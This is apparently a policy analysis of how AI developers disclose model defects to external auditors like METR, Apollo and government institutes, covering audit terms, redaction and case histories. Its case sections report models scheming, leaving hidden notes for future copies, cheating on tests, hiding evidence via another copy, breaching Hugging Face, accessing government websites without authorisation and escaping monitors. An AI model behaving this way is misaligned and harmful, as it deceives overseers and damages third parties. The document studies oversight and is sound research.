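Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Employees can therefore speak without seeing their words in a report, and the public can at least learn that the company wouldn't confirm something. However, a formal attestation about a defect is a written admission that a plaintiff would want, so OpenAI may often decline for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true.

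An audit's scope matters as much as the auditor's access. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. If an audit agreement covers only the largest training run, a developer that knows of a defect in a smaller one doesn't have to conceal it from the auditor. thezvi also pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

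### How long the auditor has

The less time auditors have, the more they depend on what the developer volunteers. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI first offered them two days on site. The visit grew to six days over three trips. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data. Nothing in the reporting suggests that OpenAI held the transcripts back on purpose, but if the researchers had stopped after two days, they would have worked from the incomplete set.

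Even six days weren't enough for the researchers to read the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A clean result from a short audit is therefore weak evidence, and a developer that wants one benefits from a tight schedule.

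Longer engagements help outsiders more, but they take more of the developer's staff time and let more people learn its secrets. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating ran for about 11 weeks. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week engagement with eight more weeks in early 2027, with wider access.

### Who may publish and who may redact

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 that assessors would control their own reports. But Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as October 5 both were seeking strict editorial control over publications. Anthropic's position had softened by October 8, a week before it announced that METR would face no veto. Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't fairly describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, only the usual right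 to remove confidential information.

Developers have some grounds for worrying about leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The companies also discussed barring assessors embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for an auditor to compare different companies' records.

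An earlier OpenAI exercise had much stricter terms. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A company can be frank with auditors under these terms, but readers of the summary can't tell whether a missing topic never came up or OpenAI removed it.

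An auditor's right to disclose that a report has been redacted lets outsiders see how much of the evidence is missing. The redacted information stays secret, so this right hardly discourages the developer from sharing it with the auditor. Under Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may still remove the evidence behind a finding if that evidence is confidential.

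### How redaction has worked in practice

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public record of how these clauses work in practice. For its first review, in October 2025, METR (2025) saw drafts with and without the redactions and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. It concluded that, on balance, Anthropic's reasons justified the redactions. For a review in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

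The next review exposed a gap in this system. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that its models would automate research had no specific redactions to check, but it relied on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR didn't review the decision to leave that evidence out. In its original review, METR (2026) had found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A company that writes its own risk report can keep evidence private by leaving it out, which gives an auditor no redaction to dispute.

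On November 5, 2026, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR had access to training and computing data, results from unreleased models, and staff interviews. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

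The agreement still let METR correct Anthropic in public using information outsiders could not have found alone, though METR could not show its working. In August, Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and told readers that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

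Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. His objection is serious, because rivals do read these documents. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes the same observation in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), but uses it to argue for publishing. Cotra argues that published evidence is the main way companies learn from each other's safety work, since they can't easily share details in private. It also lets outside scientists judge whether an evaluator is competent or merely friendly.

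Both may be right about different evidence. The redacted material concerned Anthropic's methods for making faster progress, which competitors would like to copy. A finding that a model lies about its work reveals much less about how to build a better one, so a developer would have a weaker excuse for redacting it.

The November assessment also ran on older, looser terms than the embedded arrangement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The narrow categories in the October agreement should leave Anthropic less room to redact, though how much less is uncertain because Anthropic described computing and training information as commercially sensitive when it announced the categories.

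### Whether a finding can hold up a release

None of the published terms lets an assessor stop or postpone a release. That power would make an audit much more valuable to the public, but it would also make developers much more guarded. By the earlier upper estimate, a two-week hold could cost a company like Anthropic $800 million, so its managers would hesitate to mention a defect they were unsure about.

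Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but bank examiners work under different terms. Their reports are largely secret, and managers answer their questions because the regulator can order changes and the bank can't dismiss the examiners. A bank also keeps its legal privilege when it gives documents to its supervisor. Secrecy harms the public less in banking because the people who receive the reports can act on them. METR can only write about what it finds, so nothing offsets the harm to the public from any redaction.

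When no law requires disclosure, the nearest substitute is the independent board committee required by the White House Accord. The committee could refuse to approve a release until the developer had answered the auditor's questions, so the developer could release sooner by answering quickly than by stalling. If the committee instead held back only models with admitted defects, it would penalise companies for admitting them.

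### Remedies for the conflict of interest

The best evidence on auditors paid by their clients comes from pollution control. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own emissions auditors, who routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant, and the plants went on to pollute less. A similar scheme for AI would probably do worse, because emissions are easier to measure than a model is to judge, and an inspector can repeat the reading. Still, the experiment stopped the auditor's income from depending on the client's goodwill,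 which no current AI agreement does except where donors pay.

A licensing system would keep private auditors but give the government a say in who qualifies. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, proposed in 2023 that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. An auditor that was too lenient with its clients could lose its licence. But companies would still choose among the licensed auditors and could come to favour the most lenient, unless the government assigned auditors to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

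Readers also can't tell a deep audit from a shallow one, and assurance levels would address that. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the GPT-5 checklist would rank near the bottom. An assurance level alone gives the developer no direct reason to tell the auditor more. But if insurers or government buyers insisted on a higher level, the developer would have to open its records to reach it.

Paying auditors for each defect they detect can backfire. *Both Eyes Open*, by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han (2024), models companies and auditors that gradually adopt whatever strategy pays best. In their model, companies learn which auditors are thorough and behave safely when they face one. A thorough auditor then finds nothing and earns nothing, so auditors stop investing in better methods. Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors by default and withholding payment when they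 miss unsafe behaviour that they should have caught.

An auditor that loses its fee for missing a defect has a strong reason to press the developer for everything it knows, whereas one that earns a bounty only for defects it finds itself would rather the developer kept quiet. Losing the fee depends on somebody discovering the missed defect, so this arrangement does little for defects that are unlikely to come to light.

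### Whether tougher terms would drive developers away

Developers could respond to tougher terms by giving fewer auditors access, so a small amount of honest access may be more useful than a strict contract that no developer signs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all kept the right to withdraw.

METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Evaluators may therefore soften a report because developers are free to refuse future investigations, even if the developer doesn't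 ask them to.

The events of autumn 2026 only partly support the prediction. Anthropic gave METR more access while accepting less control over publication. OpenAI's new terms also let assessors disclose more about redactions than its summer terms had, though OpenAI gave them less access than Altman had promised. Both companies were under unusual pressure after the Hugging Face breach, and more than 200 researchers had signed a letter demanding independent control of findings, so the companies might have refused the same terms a year earlier.

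The Accord has since made it awkward for its signatories to have no auditor. But it sets no terms for audits, so they can still replace a demanding auditor with an easier one. METR can hold out for better terms as long as its donors keep funding it. An auditor that depends on developers' fees is less able to refuse, so a company that wants a quiet audit can probably find someone to do it.

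## What developers have told auditors before release

Developers choose how much to volunteer to auditors, whatever their agreements allow auditors to see. The public record of what they have volunteered is short and mostly concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In many cases, the developer reviewed the account before it was published.

### What the record should show

If developers disclose defects to avoid the cost of retraction, they should be most willing to disclose those likely to surface. In the earlier example, having an auditor check a repair saved the developer 40 when the defect had a 20% chance of surfacing. With a 5% chance, the same check would save only 10. Disclosing either defect would lose the developer 30 through credibility, delay and the lower estimate for leaks and lawsuits. The developer would therefore gain 10 by disclosing the defect with a 20% chance of surfacing and lose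 20 by disclosing the one with a 5% chance.

If the hypothesis is right, developers should also disclose more after a costly retraction, whether their own or a competitor's, because managers will take the cost of finding defects late more seriously. This doesn't necessarily follow, since a higher cost of late discovery can also make leaks more expensive. But if developers disclosed no more after expensive retractions, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

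Developers that publish their models' weights would be expected to disclose less. They can't retract a model, so telling an auditor can't help them avoid a retraction, and people who misuse the model are harder to trace. However, these developers can reliably repair a defect only before release, which makes an auditor's help more valuable then. The prediction therefore holds only if avoiding a retraction is the main benefit of disclosure.

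### The cases

| Developer and model | Defect | Who learned of it, and how | When | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4 | Scheming and deception | Apollo Research, by testing a snapshot | Before release in May 2025 | Anthropic added mitigations to the final version |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Possible misuse after further training | Outside reviewers, from OpenAI's own experiments | Before release in August 2025 | OpenAI revised its experiments |
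| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Universal jailbreak of the cyber safeguards | UK AI Security Institute, by testing | Before release in spring 2026 | OpenAI says it fixed the flaw; the institute could not confirm this |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating and concealing misbehaviour | METR, from OpenAI's incident reports and its own tests | Before release, June 2026 | No announced change to the model |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Narrow cyber jailbreak | US government, through a report by Amazon researchers | Three days after release in June 2026 | Suspension, then a new classifier |
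| OpenAI, models under test | Attack on Hugging Face | The public, from Hugging Face | July 2026, before OpenAI had linked the attack to its models | Tighter test environments |
| OpenAI, models under test | Unauthorised access to Australian government websites | Australian government, by email from OpenAI | September 2026, about three months later | Apology and an offer of help |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | None reported | METR tested research ability only | Before release in September 2026 | None reported |

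OpenAI clearly volunteered its own findings before release in two of these cases, gpt-oss and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Opus 4 and GPT-5.5 cases, the developer gave an auditor access and the auditor found the defect. A developer that gives a capable tester access accepts the risk of a bad result, but it can still withhold what its own staff have found.

### Defects that testers found before launch

In spring 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found the model trying to write self-propagating worms, forging legal documents and leaving hidden notes for future copies of itself, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version to customers or use it internally. Quartz reported that Apollo had not seen as much strategic deception in any other frontier model, but Apollo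 had tested the model before Anthropic added the final version's mitigations.

Anthropic published Apollo's advice when it launched the model (Fortune, 2025). The advice appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its first to include a detailed assessment of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Publishing the advice was embarrassing but carried little commercial risk, because no customer would use the snapshot Apollo had tested. The public had less evidence about the released version. In the online discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, one critic thought it strange that Anthropic had not brought Apollo back for the final tests.

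Anthropic may have been open in May 2025 because it wanted credibility with customers and researchers, or because its staff thought publishing was right. Fear of an expensive retraction was probably not the reason, since the latest prominent retraction, OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o a month earlier, had cost OpenAI little.

Government institutes have also found weaknesses that developers then repaired. In September 2025, Anthropic described giving government researchers systems at several stages of development, unreleased configurations, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Testers also worked with early safeguards and classifier data, and their findings led Anthropic to change its defences. Sharing this kind of information comes close to telling testers about defects, because it shows them where to look.

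The UK institute's specialists took six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the institute could not properly test that version. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the new safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI's monitoring of users added some protection.

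This fits OpenAI's incentives fairly well. Once the institute had found the jailbreak, OpenAI could expect others to find it too, so fixing it was worthwhile. Letting the institute check the fix would have helped the public more than it helped OpenAI. If the launch date was the obstacle, even a short delay could have hurt OpenAI more than the reassurance would have helped it.

### What OpenAI told METR about GPT-5.6 Sol

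OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and access to the model's unedited chain of thought. It also updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier risk assessment and described incidents from its own use of the model. METR (2026) concluded from these incidents and its own observations that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In some incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

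METR found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it couldn't reliably measure the model's ability. METR normally estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

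OpenAI also told the public about the problem. Its system card estimated that the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own staff, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. At that rate, a programmer who gave the model 400 similar tasks would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. OpenAI could hardly expect to hide a defect that so many customers would encounter, so this case supports the prediction that developers disclose defects that are likely to be discovered anyway.

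METR found the disclosure reassuring. It reasoned that a company able to catch and report open misbehaviour would probably also catch something worse, and it praised OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use. It added that if later models appeared to misbehave much less, they might have learned to evade detection, and that ruling this out would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

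The Hugging Face breach soon weakened the argument for reassurance. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors had not run on the evaluations involved. OpenAI had told METR about incidents its monitoring caught, but METR could not learn from those reports what the monitoring had missed.

OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR said that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

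Anthropic's arrangement with METR for Claude Opus 5.5 in September was narrower. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and ran five tasks to judge whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic. It drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text. METR did not assess the model's alignment and had little chance of finding a defect like the one in GPT-5.6 Sol, so its report is not evidence either way on whether Anthropic knew of one.

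### Short tests and missing reports

The dispute over OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025 was about how long evaluators had to test it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months in the past. METR said it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

OpenAI gave a somewhat different account to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. In the institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI reported giving an outside evaluator more than two weeks of continuous access to o3. Both accounts can be true, because the institute asked about the longest access that any evaluator had, and others may have had much less. OpenAI also listed five bodies that had tested o3 or its early versions, including the British and American government institutes. OpenAI said it had the final say over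 what its system cards reported about their work.

The institute also asked whether companies had commissioned independent tests for dangerous capabilities before release. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had not. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, said it had, but explained that it "intended" to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name. Outsiders can't judge whether an unnamed tester is independent, or confirm that the test took place.

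During the same period, critics faulted Google and OpenAI for late or missing system cards (also called model cards). Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card some weeks later. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying it was not a frontier model. These were failures to inform the public, and either company may have told auditors more in private. But until a card is published, customers cannot compare the developer's findings with their own experience of the model.

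Some companies also make it hard for outsiders to tell them about defects. In October 2025, the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He recalls getting only an automated reply (Barton-Cooper and Gleave 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). He and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may lead companies to leave such reports unanswered, though disorganisation would explain one unanswered email equally well.

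### Late notice of two incidents at OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach shows that a company can hold evidence of a problem for weeks without understanding it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI employees noticed in May 2026 that agents supposed to work separately were exchanging messages, but did not grasp what this meant. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. The company disclosed it publicly and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI realised, about a week after the attack, that its own models were responsible. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

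METR published its review of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day before the responders made the connection. The published summary doesn't mention agents reaching the internet. OpenAI could have told METR about the odd messages, but it could not have explained a danger its own staff had not yet recognised. Not For Private Gain also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier containment failures.

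The prediction about visible defects fits this case poorly. Hugging Face was bound to investigate an attack on its own servers, so the chance of discovery was high, yet Hugging Face was the first to tell the public. The main failure was in looking for the defect, and a high chance of discovery can't prompt a developer to disclose a defect it hasn't recognised.

OpenAI's models accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation. According to The Korea Times, the access took place in June, but OpenAI did not notify the government until September, when it emailed a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the incident public. OpenAI apologised, said it should have handled its response better, and promised help for the affected agencies and a taskforce on the risks of AI agents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed to appear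 before a government committee.

How much this shows about OpenAI's willingness to disclose depends on when the company discovered the access. If it found out in September, it was slow to look. If it knew by July, it stayed silent through the weeks when the Hugging Face breach had made the harm from such incidents obvious. Either way, that breach did not lead the company to warn Australia quickly.

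Both incidents happened before the models involved went on sale, and the people who needed to know were victims, not auditors. The incidents still matter for the hypothesis because a model that isn't on sale can't be withdrawn from customers, so fear of a retraction gave OpenAI no direct reason to report what its models did in testing.

### Anthropic after the Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic's response to the government's suspension of Fable 5 is the clearest test of whether an expensive retraction leads to disclosure. It made promises on a known date, immediately after a large, unexpected loss of access to its best product.

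Anthropic published its commitments on June 30, the day the government lifted the controls. Besides the early access and the notice of significant jailbreaks described earlier, the company promised to assign technical staff to help government evaluators during testing, provide computing power for government research, and show officials its threat reports before publishing them. It also promised to join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that President Trump's June 2 executive order set up.

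At first sight, this fits the prediction. Officials had learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from a report by Amazon's researchers rather than from Anthropic, which later promised to notify them itself. If Anthropic tells officials about the next jailbreak and gives them evidence of how serious it is, they may be less likely to order another suspension.

The government may instead have demanded these commitments, and several facts support this explanation. Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with the government for the previous ten weeks on the approach in the executive order, so that work began around April 21, about seven weeks before the suspension. The company also acknowledged that its commitments combined new proposals with existing work, including nearly two years of testing with the government. Because Anthropic published the commitments on the day the controls ended, they look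 partly like the terms of a settlement.

Anthropic's uneven treatment of auditors makes it harder to choose between the explanations. A company that feared another retraction would want as many skilled testers as possible to look for jailbreaks before launch, including the UK institute, which had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to the institute for testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, although it gave access to similar American organisations.

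*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) reported that the institute wrote in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reported that later that month the White House asked the two companies to hold back their newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the British government said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so the Americans either finished their review early in that case or applied the policy unevenly.

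In October, the British government regained access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He confirmed that the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

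The harm a retraction would do to Anthropic did not change in those weeks. The UK institute's access seems to have followed decisions in Washington, so government pressure is a better explanation than the harm of a retraction for who heard from Anthropic.

Anthropic may have had its own reasons for reportedly excluding every organisation outside the United States from testing Mythos 5.1. In the summer, the UK institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment, according to Ticong. It might have wanted better controls before the next test, or been wary of an auditor that had just published something embarrassing. The second reason seems less likely, since the reported exclusion was not limited to the UK institute.

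Government pressure and the cost of retraction are hard to separate completely, because the government imposed the retraction. A state that can take a product off sale makes a defect found after release much more expensive for every developer. That would still support a narrower hypothesis, that developers disclose defects to whoever can shut them down, but it gives less reason to expect candour with a private auditor.

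Anthropic's dealings with METR changed only modestly after the suspension. Anthropic reported that METR had tested Mythos 5 before the suspension and had also tested the next version. METR's *Updates* lists four published reviews or tests of Anthropic's work between late October 2025 and the suspension, and three between the suspension and early December 2026. That is about one every two months in each period. One of the earlier reviews involved an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR (2026).

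The larger change came in October, when Anthropic let METR staff work inside the company. By then, the Hugging Face breach had increased pressure on the whole industry. OpenAI, which had faced no suspension, signed up four assessors of its own a month later. A damaging retraction can't explain OpenAI's decision, and Anthropic might have let METR in without one.

Anthropic now lets anyone submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and publish it once they have agreed on the timing with the company. But anyone reporting a jailbreak that helps with biological or chemical weapons must still join a programme that forbids them to disclose even resolved flaws without permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the weapons risk is at least as grave. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so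 he has a professional interest in better reporting channels. Still, the difference suggests that Anthropic fixed the problem that had led to the suspension without adopting a general policy of openness.

The suspension seems to have affected Anthropic's repairs more clearly. When it released Opus 5.5, the company temporarily set its filters to block a wider range of requests to protect against jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company's announcement, named the evaluators METR and Frontier Design among those who had tested the model. Blocking more requests reduces the chance of a second suspension whether or not any auditor knows about a defect.

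### Developers that publish their weights

On the surface, METR's published evaluations support the prediction about downloadable models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports. Twelve, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, describe work in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

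This comparison is weak because the two groups differ in more than their release policies. METR is an American organisation, and a Chinese company may prefer a domestic auditor or have no relationship with foreign ones. METR also doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download, so it has less reason to seek a partnership. And the list leaves out tests by other auditors.

OpenAI offers a better comparison because it has released both downloadable and hosted models. OpenAI says the outside review of its gpt-oss experiments, described earlier, took several weeks. METR published its own summary of the review in October 2025, more than two months after the release. OpenAI was at least as open about this downloadable model as it usually was about its hosted ones. It had good reason to get the experiments right the first time because it couldn't fix gpt-oss later.

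The 2025 survey results don't fit the prediction either. Zhipu, which publishes its models' weights, reported giving outside evaluators more than three weeks, compared with more than two weeks at OpenAI. xAI, which mainly sells hosted access, reported no outside tests. This evidence is weak because it comes from three companies describing themselves, one of which wouldn't name its testers. But it suggests that a company's habits and relationships matter more than whether customers can download its models.

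### What the surveys count

Industry surveys show whether a company commissions tests or publishes results, but a company can do both without telling an auditor about a particular defect before release.

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Safety Index gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A C+ means uneven tests and "little external input". Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) a D−. If costly retractions made companies more open, Anthropic might have scored higher than Google DeepMind, though the index may have appeared too soon after the suspension to show this. The earlier figure of four companies in 13, from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, counts only results that companies reported publicly.

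Public transparency is a poor guide to what a company tells auditors. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI one point for each item it had disclosed adequately about o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI got one point in total on the first 29 items, which cover training data and computing. Yet by its own account it had given early versions of o3 to five outside bodies. A company can be secretive with the public and fairly open with a few testers who have signed confidentiality agreements. A company can also be open with the public and secretive with testers, and it would score higher on a public transparency index.

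### Defects that never enter the record

Every count leaves out the defects that a developer kept quiet about and nobody discovered, which biases the record in one direction. Suppose developers find 200 defects, half with a 50% chance of surfacing and half with a 5% chance, and disclose one in five of each kind. Assume for now that every disclosure becomes public.

| | Likely to surface | Unlikely to surface |
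|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 100 | 100 |
| Disclosed | 20 | 20 |
| Kept quiet, then surfaced | 40 | 4 |
| Kept quiet, never surfaced | 40 | 76 |
| Apparent disclosure rate | 20 of 60, or 33% | 20 of 24, or 83% |

An observer sees only the defects that were disclosed and the ones that surfaced. Developers disclose 20% of defects in both columns, but they appear much more honest about the defects that are easier to hide, because fewer of the undisclosed ones surface. An observer who didn't know about the missing cases could conclude that a low chance of discovery encourages candour, the opposite of the prediction.

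Developers have mostly disclosed defects that were easy to see, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and there are hardly any examples of a developer volunteering a well-hidden one. This is some evidence that visibility affects disclosure, but developers may also have known of fewer hidden defects, since their own staff often miss the ones that users would rarely notice.

Developers may have disclosed more defects to auditors than the public record shows, because confidentiality terms can keep disclosures secret. Under the contract terms that OpenAI has published, anything an assessor learns by using an unreleased model is confidential, and the assessor needs OpenAI's written approval to publish it. If a model never goes on sale, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, that restriction may never lift, and the public may never learn that OpenAI told anyone about a defect. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether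 these secret disclosures outnumber the defects that developers hid.

Better estimates would require access to developers' internal files. An auditor could randomly sample the defects in a company's test records and check how many the company had already told the auditor about. METR's staff inside Anthropic probably have enough access to try this, provided that Anthropic doesn't know in advance which records they will check. The sample would still miss defects that nobody looked for or recorded.
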